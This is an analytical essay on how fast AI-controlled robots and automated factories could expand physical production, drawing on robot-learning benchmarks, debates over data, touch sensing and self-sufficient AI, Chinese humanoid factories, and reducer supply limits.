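The most informative test of π0.7 on a new robot body used a pair of heavy industrial arms. The training data included laundry folding by smaller robots but none by these arms. The model folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robots had often tilted the gripper.

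This is close to the teleoperation test described earlier, and on this task the AI did almost as well as people controlling the same robot body. Skilled people also failed about one time in five, which supports Lee's concern about bodies, but they were trying the task for the first time and would probably have improved with practice.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives results for two robots that appeared only in the last stage of training. With more hours of data per task, the model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a small low-cost arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. The previous version reached 6.7% on the SO101 and 33.3% on the Dexmate. The SO101 rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each could come from as few as 15 attempts. With eight successes in 15, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 79%, although a rise from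 one success to eight is unlikely to be luck. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the model has limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training data.

### New tasks and the data they need

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Longer new tasks are harder. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions, with no new recordings of movements, to train the program that chooses subtasks, and the robot could do the job alone.

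It is debatable whether this task was really new. After a long search, researchers found two episodes in their own data in which a robot handled an air fryer's basket, along with related recordings in a public dataset. The robot still had to combine pieces of experience, as people do with an unfamiliar appliance. But "unseen" in such results usually means nobody deliberately collected data for the task.

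The US company Generalist has measured how success depends on the amount of new data. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, released in August 2026, reports tests on ten short tasks, such as unzipping a pouch or opening a jar. A person demonstrated each task, and the model attempted it immediately afterwards, with the recording in its short-term memory and its parameters unchanged. In a second test, Generalist briefly trained the model on about 50 demonstrations per task. Generalist's earlier model, GEN-1, had about an hour of robot data per task.

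| Test | New data per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 folding shirts on unfamiliar arms | None | 80% |
| GEN-1.5, ten short tasks | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5, ten short tasks | 5 minutes | 83% |
| GEN-1, servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones | About 1 hour | 99% |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the rows do not form a single curve. But they suggest that a robot can learn to do a simple task roughly from almost no data, while near-perfect work takes longer. GEN-1's 99% average covers only three tasks, on which its predecessor averaged 64% and a version without pretraining (the earlier training on general data) averaged 19%. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%, and that some would need an even higher rate to be useful.

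GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds. At that pace, with a 99% success rate, it would fold 300 an hour and get three wrong. In another run it packed blocks more than 1,800 times without help. If that run was typical, the failure rate was probably below 0.2%, but Generalist chose which runs to publish.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which developers upload their own recordings and adapt the company's model to each application. So in October 2026 the company was not yet offering one model that could do any job without preparation. Growth could still be fast if the recordings take only hours.

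### Tests outside the companies

Companies choose the tasks in their own tests. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the testers choose. A tester at one of seven universities arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two models one after the other from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which models they are. After watching both, the tester scores each from 0 to 100 for progress, picks the better one and explains why.

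A statistical model then turns these choices into a ranking. In its basic form, each robot model has an ability θ, and the probability that testers prefer A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If model A's ability is one unit higher than model B's, testers should prefer A 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues add terms to this formula for the difficulty of each task and for models that are unusually good at certain tasks. Using 612 comparisons of seven models, they ranked the models more accurately than conventional tests at a single site did.

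The method gives good evidence about which model is better but little about whether any of them is good enough for work. A model could win 73% of its comparisons and still fail most tasks. The tests also used only one kind of arm, with a two-finger gripper. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine co-wrote both the RoboArena and π0.7 papers, so RoboArena is not entirely separate from the companies, although hiding the models' names from testers limits how far this could bias the results.

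The BEHAVIOR challenge, run by researchers at Stanford, tests robots on simulated household tasks. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* lists the rate of complete success but ranks entries by a score that gives partial credit. A robot that always completes three of a task's four goals would score 75% and have a complete success rate of zero. Partial credit helps researchers detect early progress, but factories need robots that finish the whole task.

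Other benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. GO-2, a model from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, averages 98.5% on the simulated LIBERO tasks and 86.6% on a version with added disturbances, according to The Robot Report. Few leaderboards track progress over time, partly because robot benchmarks are expensive to run, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

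### Language models directing robots

Another approach could reduce the need for robot data by having a general language model interpret the scene, plan, and call existing programs for grasping and moving. Better reasoning in the model would then improve robots directly, as the fast view assumes.

The results depend heavily on what those programs can already do. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes tests of models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on seven manipulation tasks. Even the strongest models failed at most of the tasks without high-level building blocks. The models tested are now well behind the best available.

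More recent results are much better. RoboLab, a simulated benchmark run by the chip maker NVIDIA, has 120 tasks. These were the success rates of four entries in early December 2026:

| Entry | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% |

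Agents hold the top two places, and AMP1 leads BiMind v0.5, the highest-ranked VLA, by about 37 percentage points on all tasks and 47 on complex ones. This is some of the strongest evidence for Cotra's view that robots' "brains" hold them back, because better control raised success on the same simulated tasks. But AMP1 also used depth measurements, which most VLAs on the list did not, and the leaderboard does not identify who ran each entry. NVIDIA reports that models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, which supports the ranking. It does not mean that AMP1 would succeed 86% of the time with real objects, and the simulation does not include motor wear.

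Google DeepMind combines the two approaches in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). A reasoning model observes the room, gives a VLA one step at a time and tries again if a step fails. This lets a robot carry out jobs that last several minutes. AI agents could also take over some of the training. *ENPIRE* describes a system in which coding agents reset a real scene, run the robot, check the result and revise the control program. If such loops work without people, learning a new task would take machine time but little human labour.

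### The data gap

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text people had already written, but no comparable record of physical work exists. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap" in *Science Robotics* in 2025, which is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years (about 876 million hours).

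The largest robot-learning datasets have grown quickly, mostly because companies now record people instead of robots.

| Company | Date | Hours of data | How many times larger Goldberg's figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | November 2025 | 270,000 | about 3,200 |
| Generalist | April 2026 | over 500,000 | about 1,750 |
| Dyna Robotics | August 2026 | over 1 million | about 880 |

The first row comes from Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, and the last from Dyna Robotics (2026), which used first-person video filmed with wearable cameras. If the largest dataset doubled every six months, it would reach 876 million hours in about five years. Reaching that size at the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist was adding in late 2025 would take about 1,700 years. Generalist's dataset grew at close to that steady rate up to April, so its record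 does not yet show that collection will keep doubling.

Money could speed this up a great deal. Paying people $20 an hour to record 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion, and less if they wore the devices while working their existing jobs. If recordings of people can teach robots, the gap is therefore a weak reason to expect decades of delay.

However, an hour of handling objects is not equivalent to an hour of reading, so a robot may need far less data or far more. It can get knowledge about objects from a language model, as π0.7 does. The variety of the robot data also matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, performance on new tasks fell much further than when they removed a random fifth. A million hours in similar kitchens could be less useful than 100,000 hours in many kinds of workplace.

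#### What the scaling laws predict

Generalist claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and performance. It has the form

*L* = (*D*ₖ / *D*)^α

where *L* is the model's error in predicting the next movement, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*ₖ and α are constants fitted for each group of tasks. The value of α makes an enormous difference. If it were 0.1, going from 1 million to 876 million hours would only halve the error. If it were 0.3, the error would fall by 87%.

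The law predicts errors in movement, not how often a robot fails at a task. A robot can follow a demonstrator's path almost exactly and still drop a screw at the moment when precision matters. Generalist also found that more pretraining raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons. That result is more relevant to factory work than the fitted law, but it is a trend on Generalist's own tasks and doesn't show how much data a robot would need to go from 99% to 99.9% success.

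### Whether cameras are enough

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, argues that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and that video records nothing they sense. In one experiment the essay describes, a person took about four times as long to light a match when their fingertips were numb, even though they could still see the match. Brooks adds that AI learned speech and images only after engineers had found good ways to capture sound and light, and that they have no comparable tradition for touch.

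If Brooks is right, a billion hours of video could leave robots clumsy. Google DeepMind's results with a five-fingered hand fit the argument fairly well. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the success rates:

| Task with the five-fingered hand | Success |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a bulb | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
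| Screwing in a bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel, while a loose grip and a rough twist can be enough to remove one. The low rates could also come from a lack of training data for a hand with 22 joint movements, so touch is not necessarily the cause.

The best evidence against Brooks's view comes from simple grippers. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that a two-fingered gripper controlled by the same model succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion. π0.7 also uses two-fingered grippers, and it can fold shirts, peel vegetables and slice a courgette using only camera images and joint positions, with no touch sensors in the fingertips. Brooks may therefore be right about human-like hands, but his argument may not apply to most factory work, because a factory can choose the gripper and redesign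 the part to suit it.

Recordings of people may also contain some indirect information about touch. Generalist's demonstrators use hand-held grippers, so they can feel the object and adjust, and the recording captures the adjustment. Remote operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, which Generalist gives as one reason remote demonstrations are slower. A robot trained on recordings from the hand-held grippers can copy the usual response to a slip, but without a sense of touch it still has to notice the slip by sight.

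### Sources that could close the gap

Video of people is the cheapest source of training data, and the strongest evidence for it comes from GEN-1. Its pretraining data came from wearable devices on people and contained no robots, yet an hour of robot data per task was enough to bring it to 99% on the three tasks. Other claims about human video are weaker evidence about useful work. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model whose embodied pretraining also relied on recordings of people. The model averages 72.5 across 28 benchmarks of how well models understand physical scenes, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, but the paper shows its robot movements only as examples.

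Simulation can produce far more attempts than real robots can, and failed attempts don't break anything. For one test, AgiBot trained GO-2 only in simulation and reports 82.9% success in the real world. GEN-1.5 could also copy a simulated demonstration with a real robot, although its pretraining data included no simulations. Much of Brooks's objection still applies, because simulation is weakest when the outcome depends on small forces, as with cloth, cables and tight threads. In those cases, a robot trained with a slightly wrong model of friction learns the wrong movement.

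Robots at work are the most direct source of training data. Goldberg proposes closing the data gap by using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then learning from the data they collect on the job. If Tesla ran its planned 20,000 training robots for 6,000 hours a year each, they would record 120 million hours annually and reach Goldberg's figure in a little over seven years. Data from robots also includes failures, which are rare in recordings of competent people. When Ai and colleagues left earlier models' test runs out of the training data, π0.7 became markedly slower at useful work.

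### The curve that would show the gap closing

A good measure of progress is how much new robot data each new generation of models needs to reach a fixed success rate on a task it has not seen. This is better than counting hours of data, which measures only what goes into training. Generalist says that in some tests GEN-1 matched its predecessor with a tenth of the data for the task, which is one such comparison between generations. To make results comparable across generations, outside testers would have to choose the tasks and workplaces, keep the robot body the same and publish every failure.

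The success rate should be high, such as 99.9% for each complete task, because the data needed to reach 60% has already fallen to a few seconds for some simple tasks and could keep falling while the last few per cent still took as much data as before. In that case robots would learn new jobs quickly but still need people nearby to deal with their mistakes. If the data needed for 99.9% also fell from hundreds of hours to one hour, including on construction sites and in repair work, a shortage of training data would no longer be a good reason to expect slow growth.

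## Factories that run without people

A robot that could learn any job in an hour would still depend on people if they did the supporting work, such as mining the ore for its motors, laying power cables and repairing worn joints. An industrial explosion could start with people doing all of that work, but how far it could go would depend on how much of the work machines had taken over.

### Closure

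A self-expanding production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and work that it can supply without people. The concept was central to NASA's 1980 summer study. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the study's plan for a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. NASA would land a 100-ton "seed" of machines, which would mine the soil, turn it into parts and assemble more machines.

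The team built on John von Neumann's idea of a machine that moves through a "sea" of spare parts, picks out the ones it needs and assembles a copy of itself. The weakness is that someone else has to supply the parts. In an extreme case the team considered, a robot "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. A factory that buys motors, gearboxes and chips and assembles them into humanoids falls between this case and full closure.

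To find the gaps, engineers would ask whether the factory can make every part it contains, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. Filling a gap requires another machine, which may contain parts that the factory can't make either. Suppose the factory has 10,000 kinds of part, and making each kind adds half a new kind to the list on average. The list grows by 5,000, then by 2,500, and so on, to a total of 20,000. If each kind adds 0.9 new kinds, the total is 100,000, and if each adds one or more, the list grows without limit. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats closure as complete only if the factory also makes every tool needed to make its parts.

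The last few per cent of a factory's materials are the hardest to obtain locally. The NASA team calculated that a lunar factory could obtain over 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Obtaining all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for a design that used 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements used in US industry. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 or 10% from Earth, as "vitamins". These would probably be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings.

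Factories that need vitamins, meaning parts they can't make themselves, cannot keep doubling in number unless the supply of those parts doubles too. If each new 100-ton factory needs 5 tons from Earth, and Earth sends 50 tons a year, the Moon gains ten factories a year whether it already has ten or a thousand. The weight of the missing parts is a poor guide to how much they limit growth. The chips in a robot weigh very little, but a robot industry that couldn't make them would stop increasing its output when the outside supply stopped growing.

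Freitas and Gilbreath report that the team concluded complete closure is possible in principle, but partial closure would be more practical at first. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be, and thought it might be cheaper to keep a few people on site to handle unforeseen problems.

### The last 5% of the work

Labour limits growth in the same way. Binder's figure of twentyfold growth, with people still doing one task in 20, assumes that all the workers freed by machines can do the remaining jobs. If none of them can, a network of mines and factories cannot grow until other people are found or trained.

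In general, if machines do a share *s* of the work and a fraction *a* of the freed workers can take over the remaining jobs, output can grow by a factor of

1 + *as* / (1 − *s*)

| Share of work done by machines | A fifth of freed workers can do the rest | Half can | All can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 4.8 times | 10.5 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 20.8 times | 50.5 times | 100 times |

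Retraining therefore matters as much as automation. At 95% automation, a network gets a little over two doublings if most of its freed workers can't do the remaining jobs, compared with more than four if they can. The calculation leaves out office workers displaced by AI, who would add to the supply of labour if they could learn the jobs.

The freed workers also have to be where the jobs are, and the tasks Lee expects people to keep doing are widely scattered. They include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, moving through crawl spaces to connect them, and working at mines, logging sites, ports and power lines.

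Scattered work also wastes labour. Suppose a remote mine has enough work for 50 full-time employees, and machines come to do 99% of it. The remaining work would occupy one employee half-time. But if a machine could jam at any hour and only a person could clear it, someone would have to be there all 168 hours of the week, which takes about four full-time employees. The mine would then save about 92% of its labour instead of 99%.

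This problem shrinks as sites get bigger. If the mine grew eightfold, the same four people would have enough to do, and the saving would be the full 99%. So scattered tasks are most limiting when growth depends on opening many small sites. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would avoid some of the problem by putting factories close together, but they would still need ore and other supplies from elsewhere.

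### Robot density

The most common measure of factory automation is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In 2025, the world average was 152, and South Korea had the highest density at 1,066 (IFR, *Press Releases*, 2026). Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur* gives more of these results, and IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives the previous year's.

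| Country | Density published for 2024 | Density published for 2025 | Employees per robot, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | 22 |
| United States | 307 | 323 | 31 |
| China | 166 | 193 | 52 |
| World | 132 | 152 | 66 |

Even in South Korea, factories employ nine people for every robot. Binder assumes that a general-purpose robot working almost non-stop does the work of four people. If each existing robot did as much, which is a generous assumption, South Korea's robots would do about 30% of all the work done by robots and employees, and the world's robots about 6%. For robots to do 95%, a country would need 47,500 robots per 10,000 employees, about 45 times South Korea's density.

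The trend in density is less reliable than the trend in the number of robots, because it also depends on employment statistics. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave a world average of 162 for 2023 and ranked China third. A year later, after China had updated its labour data, the IFR ranked it 22nd and gave a world average of 132, although factories had added robots in the meantime. The 15% rise in density in 2025 is also suspicious, because the stock of robots grew 9%, so manufacturing employment would have to have fallen by about 5%. South Korea's 13% drop in density is similarly hard to believe, because the country installed 30,000 robots that year. Revised data probably explain part of both changes.

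Density is also a poor measure of closure because it leaves out conveyors, machine tools and chemical plants, which can replace a lot of labour without robot arms. It leaves out workers in mining, construction and power supply too. A better measure would be the hours of human labour per unit of output, including hours worked by suppliers and repair contractors.

### Lights-out plants

A lights-out plant can run with nobody inside, so the owner could turn off the lights. The best-known examples belong to FANUC, a Japanese company that uses robots to help make other robots, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The term has no standard definition. It describes whether people are present during production, not how much labour the plant needs.

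An owner can truthfully call a plant lights-out even if it depends on people to build it, install its equipment, repair its machines, load materials and change the tools for new products. Suppose a plant runs empty for 30 days, and then 50 technicians spend two eight-hour days servicing it. Nobody is inside on 94% of days, yet the servicing takes 800 hours of labour, as much as five people working full time for a month.

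Cotra mentions almost fully automated factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee expects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly because machines sometimes break. These are informed opinions about the work left for people, and neither gives figures for how much there is.

### The new humanoid factories

The humanoid factories that opened in China in 2026 are a more direct test, because their owners advertise both high automation and high volume. On 29 March, Leju Robotics and the equipment maker Guangdong Dongfang Precision opened a line in Foshan with a stated capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year. The line can make one every 30 minutes, and machines do 92% of its "key processes", according to *Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, 2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily. Driverless carts deliver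 the parts, and machines assemble them using cameras and force control.

The 92% figure is weak evidence of how much labour the line saves. Newsgd's *China's first automated humanoid robot line* lists 24 precision assembly processes, so 92% could mean that machines do 22 of them. If a worker used to spend five minutes on each of those 22 and an hour on each of the other two, automating the 22 would save only 48% of the assembly time. The article also lists 77 inspection and testing procedures, which may take many more hours. It calls all 24 assembly processes "digitalized", but that could just mean that a computer tracks them.

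People still test the finished robots. *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (People's Daily Online, 2026) includes a photograph of staff testing robots in the joint venture's Foshan workshop. *The robot factory in Foshan* (Wolfenstein, 2026) adds that engineers adjust workstations, wire delicate electronics by hand and clamp robots into test harnesses. This account is plausible, but it appeared on a marketing blog and gives no source for these details, so the photograph is better evidence.

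The line's capacity also doesn't show how many robots it actually makes. Counterpoint counted only 650 humanoids shipped by Leju in the first half of 2026. At one every 30 minutes, the Foshan line could have made that many in two weeks of non-stop work. In April, Shenzhen Government Online reported that Leju was still making its Roban 2 robot on a pilot line in Shenzhen, at two hours per robot, and would move production to Foshan after certification.

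UBTech's new plant in Liuzhou also has a stated capacity of 10,000 robots a year. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) describes it as "robots making robots". At one robot every ten minutes, the plant would reach its annual capacity in about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of single eight-hour shifts. Running non-stop, it could make more than 52,000 a year. UBTech therefore seems to have planned for human working hours, although a shortage of parts or orders could also explain the stated capacity.

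At a third plant with the same stated capacity, in Beijing, a worker helps each robot through its final test. *北京・天津・河北初の年間1万台規模エンボディドAIロボット・スーパー工場を訪ねる* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a robot on a safety rope walking back and forth along a ten-metre aisle during this test.

None of these reports describes robots building another production line. The NASA team's first milestone for a self-copying factory was a system that could duplicate itself from finished parts and subassemblies. Making those parts from raw materials was a later milestone. To reach the first milestone, the humanoids made in Liuzhou would have to assemble the conveyors, carts and test rigs of a second Liuzhou plant.

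### AI-directed workers

The people who remain could become much more productive if AI directed them. This is the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, and companies could try it now because it requires no robots. Workers would wear phones that record video and sound, and AI would advise each of them as they worked. It would also coordinate people at different sites and use the recordings to improve the whole factory's process.

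Forethought bases its estimate of a tenfold rise in output on comparisons between workers and between firms. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. These differences don't measure what AI can do, because the best workers may be stronger or more experienced, and the top firms may have better machines. AI can teach other firms better methods, but it can't quickly supply them with better equipment.

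The Foshan line is more than 50% more efficient than traditional lines, according to Newsgd, but it also has new machines and a new layout, so the comparison cannot show how much AI contributed. A better test would take a factory with 20 identical lines, give AI coaching to the workers on ten of them, chosen at random, and compare the number of good products per hour of labour over several months. A 12% gain would fit Binder's estimate for better management, and a doubling would fit Forethought's figure for workers. A large gain would support the view that AI could expand physical capacity quickly, but a small one would be weaker evidence against it, because superintelligence might still produce a large gain.

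The same trial could measure how quickly newcomers learn. If coaching let a former office worker repair a conveyor after a week instead of a year, many more of the workers freed by automation could do the remaining jobs. In a network that was 95% automated, raising the share of freed workers who could do those jobs from a fifth to a half would allow more than twice as much growth, even if experienced workers got no faster.

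### Self-sufficient AI

Growth of this kind still needs people. Cotra asks when AI could do without them, and uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died of a plague. These systems would have to run power plants and repair machines, and to grow they would also have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make new chips.

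For this milestone, 95% automation may be worth almost nothing. An economy in which people did the last 5% of the work could grow twentyfold with their help and still stop soon after they disappeared. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing people from any major sector today would cut its output by 100%. The post defines three thresholds for what happens as that changes:

- *Adequacy* is the first point at which machines could produce anything in the sector without people, however slowly.
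- *Parity* is the first point at which losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy* is the first point at which removing the people would increase output, as it already would in chess.

"AI production" covers chips, chip plants, power stations and everything else that AI needs. AI reaches adequacy in it at roughly the point where AI becomes barely self-sufficient. Cotra thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy. These vary in how many people a given population of AIs needs, and in whether those people must be experts or could just follow instructions. One version has millions of robots and only a few thousand humans. Lee finds that implausible, and thinks a society where AI directed people through earpieces would need tens of millions of people.

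Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is about fifty years. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and AI research in parallel. The *Planned Obsolescence* post forecasts that AI will reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data, so reaching the thresholds in production would mainly require deploying AI widely and manufacturing enough robots and other machines for it to control. Most of Lee's doubts are about manufacturing these machines, including whether their bodies will be durable and their repairs cheap.

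Cotra's forecast also includes a route that does not need factories full of robots. Superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produces tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Slow progress in humanoid robots would therefore lower Cotra's probability less than if robots were the only route. Lee agrees that AI might eventually find such a technology but thinks it could take decades.

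### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

Even AI with good robots might not know how to run the machines it inherited. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

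Cotra replies that developers would already have trained AI on these experts' work through reinforcement learning, because chip companies could make money by automating it. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what was missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting.

The first reply depends on how much companies would gain. Lee points out that replacing the staff of an existing plant would save their salaries but might not speed up chip production much. Cotra answers that the bigger gain would come from new plants, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, and suggests moving tacit knowledge to the United States may be the main obstacle to building them there. If so, companies have a strong reason to record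 what their experts know, which supports Cotra. But they have to do this while the experts still work there, so this reply is much stronger for gradual automation than for an AI that suddenly loses its human staff.

Cotra's second reply is plausible for faults that show up quickly. It is weaker when an early production mistake shows up only in the finished chip, because an advanced chip takes months to make. AI could run many trials at once, but thinking faster would not shorten each trial.

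Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the further problem that chip plants depend on thousands of suppliers, many of which make parts too obscure to justify special training for AI. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. If robots learn physical work the same way, developers would not need a separate project for each obscure trade. Robots' test results on new tasks give this some support, but success rates of 60 to 80% are far too low to run a chip supplier without people.

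## Parts supply

Robot makers have to buy parts until machines can make their own, and the world's output of some parts would not be enough for a million humanoids a year. Anyone can check sceptics' predictions of shortages against suppliers' accounts.

### What a humanoid is made of

The most expensive parts of a humanoid are its actuators, the units that move its joints. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts them at 40 to 60% of the cost of parts, sensors at 10 to 20%, computing at 10 to 15%, and the frame and the battery at 5 to 10% each. McKinsey gives a total of $30,000 to $150,000 per robot. That range must leave out the cheapest Chinese models, because Unitree's average selling price in 2025 was about $25,000.

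| Part of an actuator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Motor | Turns electric current into fast rotation, using permanent magnets |
| Reducer | Trades the motor's speed for torque |
| Roller screw | Takes the reducer's place in joints that push in a straight line |
| Encoder | Measures the joint's position |
| Torque sensor | Measures how hard the joint is turning |

With a reducer ratio of 100 to 1, a motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with up to 100 times the torque. Humanoids use three kinds of reducer:

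- In a *planetary* reducer, small gears circle a central gear inside a toothed ring. Makers use these in joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs.
- In a *cycloidal* reducer, an off-centre disc rolls around the inside of a ring of pins. These are common in elbows.
- In a *strain wave* or *harmonic* reducer, an oval plug bends a thin, flexible gear against a rigid ring. If the gear has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug moves the gear by only two teeth, which gives a ratio of 100 to 1. These are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

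### The ceiling formula

If the world makes *S* of a part each year and each robot needs *n* of them, that part limits production to *S*/*n* robots. The scarcest part sets the ceiling for the whole robot:

maximum output = the lowest value of *S*/*n* across all parts

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and that a humanoid needs 6, so there are enough for at most 500,000 robots. The supply of cycloidal reducers, about 2 million at 4 per robot, gives the same limit. The supply of strain wave reducers, about 12 million, is enough for a million robots, which implies 12 in each.

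| Part | Humanoids a year if they got the world's entire supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

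Making more planetary reducers would not allow more robots to be built unless the supply of cycloidal reducers also grew. Tesla's Fremont line alone would need twice the world's current output of both types to run at its full capacity of a million robots a year, if Optimus used the same mix of parts.

The supply of cameras and batteries is far from limiting robot production. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. It also makes 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If each robot carried 2 kilowatt-hours, 10 million robots would use 1% of that.

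### Why the real ceiling could be lower

Other buyers already use most of these parts. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that each quadruped has four planetary reducers, so the 81,000 quadrupeds of 2025 took about 11% of the world's supply. If other buyers kept half of the planetary reducers, the ceiling would fall to 250,000 humanoids.

Humanoid makers could outbid many of these buyers. Laifual Drive, a Chinese maker of strain wave reducers, charged an average of about 571 yuan each in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*. Twelve would cost roughly $1,000, so tripling the price would add only about $2,000 to the cost of a robot.

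A bigger problem is that many existing parts are the wrong size or quality. Musk said Tesla tried existing motors, actuators and sensors in Optimus but "nothing worked for a humanoid robot at any price", according to a forum post under TechSpot's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges*. Agility Robotics started with off-the-shelf motors for Digit but had to modify them heavily, according to McKinsey.

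MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* estimates that manufacturers made about 15,700 roller screws for humanoids in 2025 and had capacity for 19,000. If each robot used ten, that capacity would be enough for 1,900 robots, compared with 1.5 million if every roller screw in the world were suitable for humanoids.

The estimate of 12 million strain wave reducers may also be too high. According to Bamboo Works, Laifual sold about 290,000 in 2025 and had 21.4% of the Chinese market by volume. That implies a Chinese market of about 1.4 million. China installs almost 60% of the world's industrial robots. If it also bought 60% of the strain wave reducers, world sales would be about 2.3 million, enough for only 200,000 humanoids.

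Even the size of the Chinese market is uncertain. Laifual's average price and its 12.9% share of revenue imply a market of about 1.3 billion yuan in 2025, but Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) gives 3.8 billion. At the same average price, the larger figure would raise the ceiling to nearly 600,000 robots. Strain wave reducers could therefore be at least as scarce as the other two kinds.

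### Why it could be higher

Denain and Rivière think their output figures for motors, roller screws, torque sensors and encoders are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little data. Motors look plentiful. The Chinese company Leadshine reported selling more than a million servo axes in the first half of 2026 (Leadshine, 2026). If each humanoid needs 22, one for each reducer, that is enough for 45,000 humanoids, about twice as many as all manufacturers shipped in those six months.

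The ceiling also applies to only one design. Humanoidalpha's *Harmonic Drive Systems* reports that the company, the Japanese market leader in strain wave reducers, counts about 12 reducers in a humanoid's two arms and at least 8 in its legs. Putting the arms on a wheeled base would eliminate the leg reducers, including the planetary reducers in load-bearing joints. Most factory floors are flat, so robots built for factories might lose little by having wheels.

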